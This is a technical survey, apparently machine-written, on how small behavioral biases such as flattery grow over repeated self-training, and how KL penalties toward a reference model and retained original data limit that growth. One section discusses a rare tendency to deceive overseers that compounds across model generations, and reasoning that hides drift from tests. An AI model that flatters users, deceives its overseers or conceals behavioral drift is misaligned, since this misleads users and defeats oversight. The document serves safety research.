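# Limiting the growth of small behavioral biases in repeated self-training: KL penalties toward a reference model and retained original data

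## Self-training rounds, small biases and the three measures against their growth

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of mostly human-written text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, selected datasets. Some of the text in both stages now comes from earlier models. In self-training, a model learns from text it wrote itself. Developers do this because good human examples are scarce, and sometimes because it works better. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on the models' own correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. This worked better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

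A model trained on its own text also relearns its own biases. If each round makes a bias slightly stronger, one that hardly anybody noticed at the start may later shape much of the model's behavior. Three measures might slow this growth. Developers can add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself during training. They can also mix human-written or earlier data into every round, or keep all the data from past rounds.

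### One round, step by step

In a self-training round, a model generates data, the developer may filter or rank it, and the developer then trains a model on what remains. The new model generates the data for the next round. Singh and colleagues have the model write many solutions to each problem and train only on those that an automatic check marks as right. Reward-ranked fine-tuning, described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), instead keeps outputs with high reward scores. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied a loop with no selection. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions and trained on every answer, five rounds in a row.

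The running example is a chat assistant that flatters its users in 1% of its answers (an invented figure), for instance by praising a weak business plan or agreeing with a claim it could have corrected. To train a better successor, its developer has the assistant write four answers to each of many thousand questions. A scoring model picks the best answer to each question, and the successor trains on those answers.

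If the scoring model neither favors nor penalizes flattery, the share of winners that flatter stays at 1%. If a flattering answer always outscores a plain one, a winner flatters whenever at least one of the four candidates does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If each successor also reproduces the share in its training data exactly, the share rises to 15% after the second round, 47% after the third and 92% after the fourth. No real scoring model favors flattery that consistently, so these figures are the worst case for four candidates and exact copying.

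The direction of the effect is realistic, though. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that picking the best-scoring answer raises the rate of a behavior exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with score among the answers the model gives before selection. Selection therefore strengthens a bias already in the scores rather than creating one. Scores derived from human preferences often do favor flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Scoring answers with a program that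 checks mathematics is safer in this respect, because flattery raises the score only if flattering solutions are correct more often.

### Copying, decay and growth

A disposition, or trait, is a tendency to behave in a certain way. Experimenters measure it as the share of outputs that show the trait or as a score from another model acting as judge. Over several rounds, a trait can hold steady, fade or grow. Amplification means growth beyond the trait's level in the first model.

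Without selection, a model trained on its own answers should be expected to copy its current behavior. Sumit and colleagues explain that training on an answer makes it more likely, but if the model drew its answers from exactly its own probabilities, the updates toward different answers cancel on average and the expected change is zero. This applies only to the average update. A finite sample and the training procedure still add noise, so a 1% trait can become more or less common.

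Actual loops depart from the ideal case. Sumit and colleagues tested a standard loop that trained twice on each answer and used top-p sampling, a common rule that discards the least likely tokens. Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, fell by 60%. In a single run with one pass over exact samples, entropy stayed flat. They tracked confidence but not any trait. However, the same sampling rule can remove a rare trait while the model becomes more confident. In the running example, suppose every flattering answer opens with a word to which the model gives 1% probability, and a plain opening gets the other 99%. The rule never draws the flattering opening, so flattery disappears from the training data after one round.

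*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) draws on a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases a model brings to its data, if the model's learning from examples in its prompt approximates Bayesian inference. This is consistent with the zero-average argument, which applies to a model that already matches the distribution it samples from. The Bayesian learner instead starts each generation with prior biases and has only a limited sample to correct them.

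Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, looked for all three outcomes in small and medium-sized open models. They planted one of seven traits, among them sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, and had a judge model score the answers from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first trained model at the fourth cycle or later. In most supervised runs the trait persisted or faded. Small differences in the first training set could change the outcome. In one setup, the optimism trait grew when that set held 24 examples and nearly vanished when it held 26. The 15-point threshold protects against noise in the judge's scores, but a rise in flattery from 1% to 4% of answers would fall below it.

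A trait can therefore grow at two points in a round. Selection can raise its share in the training data, as in the worst case above, or the trained model can show the trait more often than its training data does. In the theory of retained data, this second effect is a per-round gain.

### Trait growth is separate from model collapse

Research on repeated self-training has mostly concerned model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity when models train again and again on generated data. *Position* (2025) shows that researchers use the term in conflicting senses, and *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats its count of eight definitions, which range from a rapid drop in performance to the disappearance of whole kinds of output. One of the older definitions, early collapse, is the loss of the rare parts of the original distribution, so collapse in that sense would *remove* a 1% habit.

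A bias can also grow before general quality drops, which is more worrying. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) followed a gender gap in a test where a model infers people's occupations from their biographies. Under repeated training on synthetic text, the gap generally widened before scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell significantly. The gap did not widen in models trained on human-written text. In Sumit and colleagues' loop, accuracy barely moved over five rounds, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it fell from 86.7% to 80% among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident. A developer who watches only an average quality score could miss either change. In some of Roe and colleagues' runs, however, the two problems appeared together, and the trait rose while the text decayed into repeated emojis.

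### The KL penalty and the reference model

KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With *P* for the model in training and *Q* for the model it should stay close to, the definition is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where *x* runs over the possible answers. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier *P* makes it than *Q* does, and then averages over the answers that *P* gives. The result is zero only if the two models assign identical probabilities. It becomes large when *P* often gives answers that *Q* almost never gave.

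If the trained model *P* differs from the reference model *Q* only in how often it flatters, and *Q* flatters in 1% of answers, the KL divergence is about 0.026 when *P* flatters in 4% of answers. It is about 1.6, some sixty times as much, when *P* flatters in half of them. Because the divergence is small in the early stages of growth, a weak penalty may not prevent them.

The reference model takes the role of *Q*. It is a frozen model, and training penalizes departures from it. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual method multiplies the KL divergence by a coefficient, beta, and subtracts the result from the model's reward for its answers. Beta is the penalty strength, so a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference. Some authors, including Shapira and colleagues, use beta for the inverse quantity, so a larger beta in their work means a weaker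 penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, has a pull toward a reference model built into its formula.

Lambert writes that the reference is most often the model as it stood after instruction training, but that it can also be a later checkpoint (a saved state of the model). A fixed reference remains the initial model in every round. If the reference is instead reset to the latest checkpoint, the penalty limits the change in each step but does not directly limit the total change over many rounds.

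### Replacing, mixing and accumulating data

The other two measures act on the training data. The baseline for both is replacement, in which the developer trains each round only on the newest generated data. After the first round, the training set contains no human text, only the previous model's output, including its errors.

In mixing, a constant fraction of every round's data is original or fresh human data. This fraction is called the retained share, or alpha. A variant keeps data from earlier rounds. In accumulation, the developer trains each round on the original data plus all the data generated so far. With batches of equal size, the proportion of human data falls from half in the first round to a sixth in the fifth.

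Most of the evidence for these two measures concerns collapse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a result for OPT-125m, a very small language model, in which retaining 10% of the original data coincided with lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text. It also notes that error can stay bounded when models train on all the data accumulated so far, and that the outcome depends on which real data remain and how closely the synthetic data match them.

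For a trait such as flattery, retained human text dilutes the assistant's bias only if it contains less flattery than the assistant's output. If the retained data consist of answers that human raters preferred, and raters like agreement as much as the Anthropic data suggest, the developer would be preserving the bias that the mixture was supposed to weaken.

### Restarting or continuing

The developer can either restart each round from the initial weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) or continue from the weights that the previous round produced. A restarted model can inherit a trait only through the data, while a continued model can also inherit it through the weights.

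Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model in every round to limit drift from it. They compared their method with ReST, an earlier method that continues from the last round's model. Their method performed similarly on the trained task and transferred much better to other tasks. But ReST also trains on human-written outputs, which their method leaves out, so the two methods differ in their data as well as their starting point.

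Roe and colleagues also changed two things at once in their repeated DPO experiments. Traits reliably grew in the continuing version and mostly did not in the restarting one. But each cycle used its starting checkpoint as the reference model, so switching from continuing to restarting also replaced a moving reference with a fixed one, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two effects. The starting point also does not always make a visible difference. *Break Step* (2026) found that for one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, continued and restarted chains matched in diversity and perplexity at the third generation.

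### Why a rare deceptive tendency is the hard case

A tendency to mislead the people who oversee a model is harder to notice than flattery and more harmful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a possible future in which today's rare misaligned behavior compounds as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". Selection could contribute to this, because the scoring model rates a successful deceptive answer as a good one, which makes it at least as likely to be selected as an honest answer.

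Small biases are also hard to measure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a study in which a misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Nobody can tell whether the model changed without knowing how much two tests of an unchanged model differ. The paper's test, with 180 questions for each of its two main dispositions, can reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time would on average do so fewer than two times in 180 questions. In the worst case above, the step from 1% to 4% is near the limit of what such a test can detect, and two rounds later the share is 47%.

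Kaplan also found that reasoning before answering can hide larger shifts in a model's behavior. He fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. He produced this drift deliberately in a single fine-tuning, so it is not evidence of growth over rounds, but it shows that a developer could pass a changed model on to the next round without noticing. Most experiments on repeated training have measured substitutes for deception, such as political slant, personas and answer length, in small open models, so applying their results to a deceptive disposition is an inference.

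The research agenda "Supervising AIs Improving AIs" described the problem early, apparently in 2023. Pope, who wrote it up from work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, imagined a model that cleans the training data for its successor and deletes whatever it finds "factually implausible". A slight prejudice against some group would lead the model to keep hostile texts and delete favorable ones. The next model would be more prejudiced and clean the data accordingly. The agenda raised the same concern about any mildly held belief or preference. It drew possible remedies from research on models that learn one task after another. Developers of such models train again on stored past data, which is similar to mixing in original data, or penalize changes to important weights, which is similar to the KL penalty. Pope warned that stored data can itself amplify a bias if its contents depend on the model's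 past choices. He left open whether weight penalties suit the fine-tuning of language models.

Each of these measures has settings at which it trivially prevents the bias from growing. With a large enough beta, the model never leaves its reference, and with a retained share of 100%, it never trains on its own outputs. Self-training then cannot amplify the assistant's flattery, but the model also learns nothing from its correct solutions, which were the reason for self-training. Evaluations therefore have to measure how much each measure prevents both growth of the trait and learning at the same setting.

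## Theory of retained data: replacing, mixing and accumulating

How much original data a developer has to keep depends on how much each round of self-training amplifies the trait. A simple mathematical model of a single trait shows the exact relationship. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result, and it is valid only while the trait is rare.

### The trait share under each measure

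Let *p* be the share of the original data that shows the trait, such as the 1% of answers that are flattering in the running example. A model trained on data with trait share *m* shows the trait in a share (1 + *g*)*m* of its answers, where *g* is the per-round gain. If *g* = 0.2, training on data with 1% flattery produces a model that flatters in 1.2% of its answers. Round 1 uses only original data, and every round restarts from the same initial weights.

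Under replacement, each model's share is (1 + *g*) times that of the model before it. After *t* rounds the share is

$$x_t = (1+g)^t\,p$$

With *g* = 0.2, this is 6.2 times the original share after 10 rounds, so flattery has risen from 1% to 6.2%. After 22 rounds the formula would give a share above half, but it no longer applies by then because the trait is no longer rare.

With a retained share of α (alpha), the latest model supplies the rest of each training set:

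$$x_t = (1+g)\,\big[\alpha p + (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1}\big]$$

The previous model's share enters the next one multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − α). If this factor is below 1, which requires α > *g*/(1 + *g*), the growth stops at a plateau:

$$x^{*} = \frac{(1+g)\,\alpha}{(1+g)\,\alpha - g}\;p$$

For *g* = 0.2, the retained share α has to exceed one sixth to keep the trait bounded. At α = 0.3, the trait is 2.0 times its original share after 10 rounds and never exceeds 2.25 times. At α = 0.1, the factor is 1.08, so the trait keeps growing by at least 8% per round.

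Under accumulation with equal-sized rounds, the training set in round *t* consists of *t* batches. The newest model adds a batch whose trait share is (1 + *g*) times the current average. That raises the average by a factor of only 1 + *g*/(*t* + 1), because the new batch is a small part of the whole. Multiplying these factors together gives

$$x_t = p\,\prod_{k=1}^{t}\Big(1+\frac{g}{k}\Big) \;\approx\; c\,t^{\,g}\,p$$

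where *c* is a constant close to 1 for small gains (1.09 for *g* = 0.2). The growth never stops, but it becomes extremely slow. At *g* = 0.2, each doubling of the trait takes 32 times as many rounds as had already passed.

| Training data (*g* = 0.2) | Trait after 10 rounds, relative to the original share | After 100 rounds | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 6.2 | formula no longer valid | none |
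| 10% retained | 3.9 | formula no longer valid | none |
| 30% retained | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Accumulation | 1.75 | 2.7 | none |

For about the first 36 rounds, accumulation keeps the trait lower than a 30% retained share does, and then the order reverses. Few developers run that many rounds on one lineage of data, so in practice the size of the gain matters more than the lack of a plateau under accumulation. With *g* = 1, accumulation multiplies the trait by 11 in 10 rounds, and a retained share would have to exceed one half to produce a plateau.

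Selection can push the gain much higher. In the worst case described earlier, selection among four candidates nearly quadruples a 1% trait in one round, so the minimum retained share is about 75%. If the developer keeps only 30% human answers, flattery climbs from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21%, 43%, 63% and 69% over six rounds. It levels off near 70% because the other 30% of the training set is human text that hardly ever flatters. A missing plateau in the simple model therefore means that nothing stops the trait while it is rare, not that the trait takes over completely.

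The plateau is proportional to the trait's share in the retained data, so using human answers with half as much flattery would halve it. The minimum value of alpha would stay the same because it depends only on the gain, so cleaner human data cannot make up for having too little of it. Retained data also sustains traits that would otherwise fade, which helps if the trait is honesty but not if it is flattery. With *g* = −0.2, replacement reduces a trait to about a tenth of its original share in 10 rounds, while a 30% share of retained data keeps it above half.

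The model's weakest assumption is that the gain is constant. In practice, the gain may change with the amount of data, the round and the trait's frequency. Published theory mostly concerns test error, and its conclusions depend on what causes the departures in each round.

### Bounded test error under accumulation

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that accumulation keeps test error bounded in linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relation to noisy data. They start with *T* real data points in *d* dimensions and fit a model. The fitted model then generates *T* new labels for the same inputs, with fresh random noise of variance σ², and they fit the next model to everything so far. The proof requires Gaussian inputs, more data points than dimensions and noise that averages zero. The expected test error after *n* rounds is then

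$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

An earlier analysis by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, which they extend, found that under replacement the error is the same leading fraction times *n*. After 10 rounds, the error is 10 times that of the first model under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation, where it never exceeds about 1.64 times. Accumulation limits the error because each new batch has less weight than the last. Noise from round *i* makes up a fraction 1/*i* of the final average, and because the error is squared, its contribution falls to 1/*i*².

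Dataset size does not explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a loop that samples an ever larger dataset from the latest model and discards all older data. Its error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of *n*.

They then trained small language models from scratch, round after round, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters started with a cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, of 1.82. By the fourth round the loss was 2.39 under replacement, 2.18 with the growing all-synthetic dataset and 1.74 under accumulation. Llama-2 models of up to 126 million parameters followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" starting data, so the experiment tests whether a model keeps its original distribution, whatever its source.

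Accumulation worked less well for models that generate pictures of faces, where it slowed the rise in error considerably but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer showed less common ones such as glasses and accessories. The models could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them, so they had become less likely to generate glasses without losing the ability to do so.

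### Mixing real data, and the dispute over collapse

The main stability result for mixing comes from Quentin Bertrand and colleagues (2023). According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary, Bertrand's group kept the size of the training set and the proportion of real data constant across rounds. Retraining avoids collapse if the first model approximates the real distribution well enough and the proportion of real data is large enough. The condition on real data resembles the minimum value of alpha in the trait model. The condition on the first model has no counterpart there, since the trait model assumes that every round restarts from the same weights and differs only in its data.

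*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob and colleagues, is the main opposing paper. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites it for the finding that small fractions of synthetic data can cause strong collapse. On that account, a model trained on mostly real data may still collapse.

The two positions need not contradict each other, because bounded error can still be much worse than the error that real data would have achieved. In the regression formula, ten accumulated rounds leave the error at 1.55 times that of the first model, whereas ten rounds' worth of real data would have cut it to roughly a tenth, if the data points far outnumber the dimensions. The synthetic data added no information about the true relation. This is not collapse if the term means that error explodes, but it is if the term means that more data no longer improves the model.

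Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions of model collapse in their position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, and trace one dispute over the term to a single figure. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues had trained an image generator on accumulating data, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They called this collapse because their implicit definition included any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because they reserved the word for error that grows without limit.

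Schaeffer and colleagues are not neutral in this dispute, since Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also co-wrote the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. They argue that many alarming results depend on deleting all earlier data after each round, which developers of large models do not do in pretraining. Self-improvement loops are different. The loop in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, for example, trained only on the model's own answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that losing rare data is a real threat, and a rare disposition would be found in rare data.

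### Why bounded test error does not bound a trait

The regression proof depends on noise that averages zero, so errors from different rounds partly cancel. But when a trait has a positive gain, every round pushes it the same way. The formula that Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived for the fitted weights covers this case too, although they did not use it for that purpose. It adds up the noise of all rounds, dividing the noise of round *i* by *i*. If each generated batch carries a constant push in one direction, the total push is proportional to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. It reaches about 1.9 pushes after 10 rounds and 4.2 after 100. If the push is also proportional to the trait's current size, the trait grows as *t* to the power *g*, as in the trait model.

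Test loss is also a poor way to detect a trait. Suppose an assistant goes from flattering in 1% of answers to flattering in 92%, and is otherwise unchanged. On a test set where 1% of answers flatter, its cross-entropy loss rises by about 2.4 per answer (in natural-logarithm units). This increase occurs only once per answer, because once it is clear from the opening that an answer doesn't flatter, the model predicts the rest as well as before. Spread over 200 tokens, the increase is 0.012 per token. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, the loss of the accumulating GPT-2 model fell by 0.07 over three rounds. A drop of that size would hide the increase, so a developer could see the loss fall while the assistant became much more flattering.

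Experiments support the separation between model collapse and bias growth. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed political slant in GPT-2 and found that it kept growing even when their countermeasures, including accumulation, reduced model collapse. A bound on the bias itself requires an assumption about how faithfully each model copies its data, as in the bound Taori and Hashimoto (2023) derived.

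### Iterated learning: biases that come from the learner

The trait model does not explain where the gain comes from. One possible source is iterated learning, in which each learner acquires a language or habit from the previous learner's output. Cognitive scientists have studied this process for decades, and *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to language models.

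In the Bayesian version, a learner's prior is the set of expectations it brings to its data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* recounts the central result, which Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007. If every learner has the same prior and sees only the previous learner's output, the chain converges to the prior, and the influence of the original data disappears. Ren and colleagues' proof, described earlier, extends this result to chains of language models. Both their proof and their experiments concern learning from examples in a prompt, with the model's weights fixed.

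An invented example shows how this differs from a constant gain. Suppose a learner expects flattery in 10% of answers and holds that expectation as firmly as if it had seen 10 answers. In each round it learns from 90 new answers. After training on original data with 1% flattery, it flatters in 1.9% of its answers. Under replacement, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 10%, so flattery reaches 6.9% after 10 rounds and approaches 10% over time. If original data makes up 30% of each round's training data, flattery settles at about 3.4%.

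Accumulation does far better here than in the trait model. The rate stays at 1.9% on average in every round, because answers that match a Bayesian learner's own predictions teach it nothing new. The prior also has less influence as the dataset grows. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved a related result about chains of learners who teach each other languages. If the training sessions stay the same length, the chain eventually loses the language, but lengthening the sessions slightly and steadily prevents this.

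Whether accumulation stops a trait or only slows it therefore depends on whether the gain shrinks as the training set grows. A bias that comes from having too few examples should shrink, but one that comes from the scoring model should not, because the added answers are scored with the same preference.

Answer length is a real example of a bias that grows with selection. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), repeated DPO without a length penalty produced responses that averaged 5,600 units of length by the third round, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. The win rate against the comparison model also rose, but it was only 12% after correction for length. A length penalty largely removed the growth.

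Biases do not always grow steadily, however. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* put LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations of self-training, each time training a copy of the base model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model. The share of regular word forms in LLaMA-2's English rose in every generation, from 0.62 to 0.87, as the theorem predicts. But a measure of compositionality, or how systematically the form of a sentence follows its meaning, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The same rise and fall occurred when the initial data were already as regular as possible, so the removal of noise alone cannot explain the early rise.

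The paper suggests that fine-tuning changes the weights and can briefly reorganize what a model has learned, while Ren and colleagues' proof concerns models with fixed weights. An experimenter who stopped at the third generation would have reported a gain in compositionality, whereas the longer run found a loss. Neither measure is a disposition, but experiments on dispositions could mislead in the same way, since many run only a few rounds.

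The selection method also mattered. Keeping a random 70% of the passages changed almost nothing, and compositionality still ended at 0.33. Keeping the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could use their content held compositionality at 0.48. The same filter slowed the growth of regular word forms, which reached 0.71 instead of 0.87. Selection worked against the model's own bias here, but the direction of its effect depends on what the scores reward.

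### Loops in which people choose the outputs

Most self-training pipelines select which outputs to train on, so results on curated loops are closer to practice than results on plain copying. Damien Ferbach and colleagues (2024) studied a single model that trains repeatedly on the outputs that people prefer. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), they found that the model's outputs can converge to the distribution with the highest expected reward, where reward means how much people like an answer. If people like being flattered, the model can end up flattering them wherever that gets the highest reward.

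In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) also let the preferences change. Users choose among the model's outputs, and their taste gradually moves toward what the model shows them. If training uses only the chosen outputs, any output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' taste takes over completely. If the training data also contain enough reference data (real data from a fixed distribution), the loop reaches the same end state from every starting point.

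For fixed preferences and a very large number of candidates per choice, they derived the end state exactly. In the notation used above, with α for the retained share, it is

$$x^{*} = \alpha\,p\,\frac{Z}{Z-(1-\alpha)\,e^{\tau r}}$$

Here *r* is the reward of an output, τ is how sharply users act on differences in reward, and *Z* is the average of *e* to the power τ*r* over the model's outputs. The formula gives the same minimum for alpha as the trait model while a trait is rare, and it remains valid once the trait is common. For example, a loop might have only flattering and plain answers, 1% flattery in the reference data and a selection advantage of 1.2 to 1 for flattering answers. Flattery then settles at 1.8% with 30% reference data and at 4.2% with 20%. With 10%, which is below the minimum of one sixth, it climbs over dozens of rounds and settles at 41%. The 1.8% is lower than the trait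 model's 2.25% because selection acts only on the generated answers, not on the human ones.

The general guarantee of a single end state is weak in practice because its condition involves constants that grow very quickly with τ. Even if users barely distinguish between outputs, the condition requires more than five sixths of the data to be reference data. At τ = 1 it requires more than 99.7%, and at τ = 5, the value used in Wei and colleagues' main image experiments, it allows only about one generated example in ten billion. Wei and colleagues describe the constants as worst-case values, and their experiments support this. When 90% of each training set was reference data, an image generator kept its ten classes close to equal shares for 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. Without reference data, the preferred class rose from about 10% to over 95% in the airplane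 run. The proof therefore shows that some share of real data is enough to guarantee a single end state, but it does not give a useful estimate of that share.

Wei and colleagues also showed that the choice of reference data can matter more than the amount. They wanted each of four image classes to keep at least 8% of the output. All four fell below this level when evenly distributed reference data made up half of each training set. When they chose the reference data to meet this goal, a third of each training set was enough, though the total cost was slightly higher because the four classes were the most expensive to collect. A developer who wants to limit flattery could similarly choose human answers that correct or disagree with the user. This works only for traits that the developer has thought of, whereas a plain sample of original data also dilutes unknown ones.

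Zhang and colleagues analyzed two models that train on each other's outputs as well as their own. They proved that the loop converges if the share of real data in both models' training exceeds a threshold. Above that threshold, each model's alignment score (its average reward on a chosen test) differs from that of a model trained only on real data by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share. This is closer to a bound on a trait than a bound on test error is. However, the proof assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. The bound also limits absolute rather than relative change, so it could allow a 1% trait to double or triple.

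Their experiments show that training on more human-selected data can lower a model's reward. One image generator's users preferred warm colors and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers raised the share of selected images in the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%, which lowered the share of real images from 50% to 40%. This raised the warm model's reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In the setting where more came from the cool model, the extra selected images lowered the reward, because many of them reflected the cool model's preferences. A similar problem arises for assistants if the fresh "human" data that a developer collects from the web contains text from other assistants. In the trait model, such text raises the trait share of the retained data, and therefore the plateau.

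Zhang and colleagues also trained two small language models, one to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, entirely on each other's data. Each model's score hardly changed on its own task but changed clearly on the other's kind of text. A trait can likewise change on inputs that a developer's tests do not cover while the tested behavior looks stable.

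## Theory of the KL penalty: fixed and moving references

A KL penalty acts on the model, while retained data acts on the training set. How far a trait can grow under the penalty depends on how much extra reward the trait earns, on the penalty's weight beta, and on whether the developer resets the reference between rounds.

### The best model under a KL penalty

With *P* and *Q* as before and *r*(*x*) as the reward for answer *x*, training with the penalty maximizes

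$$J(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Lambert solves this problem exactly. Writing *r*(*x*) as β times the logarithm of *e* to the power *r*(*x*)/β merges the two sums into one. Dividing by a constant *Z*, chosen so that the resulting probabilities add up to one, gives

$$J(P) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^{*}), \qquad P^{*}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

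The term with *Z* does not depend on *P*, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is *P*\*. This model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

A trait's odds are easier to work with than its share. The odds of flattery are the share of answers that flatter divided by the share that do not. If every flattering answer earns Δ more reward than every plain one, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by *e* to the power Δ/β. The log odds rise by Δ/β, so halving β doubles this increase.

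### Fixed and moving references

The formula for *P*\* contains the reference, the reward and beta, but not the model that starts the round. If the reference and reward stay fixed, every round therefore has the same optimum, whether the developer restarts or continues from the previous round's model.

Suppose the reference flatters in 1% of answers and flattery has a reward advantage of 0.5β. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are invented.) At the optimum, the odds of flattery are 1.65 times those of the reference, so its share rises from 1% to 1.6% and stays there after ten rounds or a hundred. Real training often stops short of the optimum, so if each round continues from the previous model, flattery could rise for several rounds under a fixed reference as it approaches 1.6%.

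With a reference that moves to the latest model, each round multiplies the odds again and the exponents add up. After *t* rounds the model is

$$P_t(x) \;\propto\; Q(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)/\beta}$$

In the example, flattery reaches 11% after five rounds and 60% after ten. The same update is standard in reinforcement learning. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) presents it as mirror descent. Each new policy is the previous one reweighted toward actions with high estimated value.

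The KL penalty is active in each of these rounds, and no round moves the model more than about 0.03 nats from its predecessor (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). After ten rounds, however, the model is 2.1 nats from where it started. The per-round divergence gives little sign of this drift, so a developer who resets the reference should also track the divergence from the original model.

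Ten rounds at a given beta with a moving reference have the same optimum as one round at a tenth of that beta with a fixed reference. In this idealized setting, a moving reference therefore offers the same tradeoff between flattery and useful skill as a fixed one, but it makes the total amount of optimization depend on the number of rounds, which a developer may not think of as a safety setting. The equivalence fails if the reward changes between rounds. It also fails if the model has to learn answers that the original reference almost never produces, because in practice a single round cannot learn much from answers that never appear in its samples, whereas a chain of rounds can reach them gradually.

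A fixed reference can also limit useful improvement, which is why developers move it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "stale reference" problem, in which the penalty grows as the model improves and eventually prevents further improvement. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains models that describe images, using increasingly difficult material and resetting the reference at each stage. It derives that rewards add up across stages and presents this as a benefit. This is a benefit if the rewards are right, but rewards for flattery would add up in the same way as rewards for correct descriptions.

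### References that move part of the way

A developer can also move the reference only partly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyzed a reference that blends the current model with a fixed base model. They studied identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO in which an answer's reward is its chance of beating another sampled answer. Call the weight on the current model ρ. It is 0 for a fixed reference and 1 for one that the developer resets completely. In their formula the weights apply to the logarithms of the probabilities, so the shift in log-odds follows a simple rule. Each round keeps a fraction ρ of the previous shift and adds Δ/β. The total settles at

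$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta\,(1-\rho)}$$

For the same example, with a trait at 1% and an advantage of 0.5β, the shares are:

| Weight on the current model (ρ) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | 7.3% | 21% | 60% |
| 1 (fully moving) | 1.6% | 11% | 60% | 100% |

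A reference that keeps just a tenth of its weight on the original model still limits the trait, but only to 60%.

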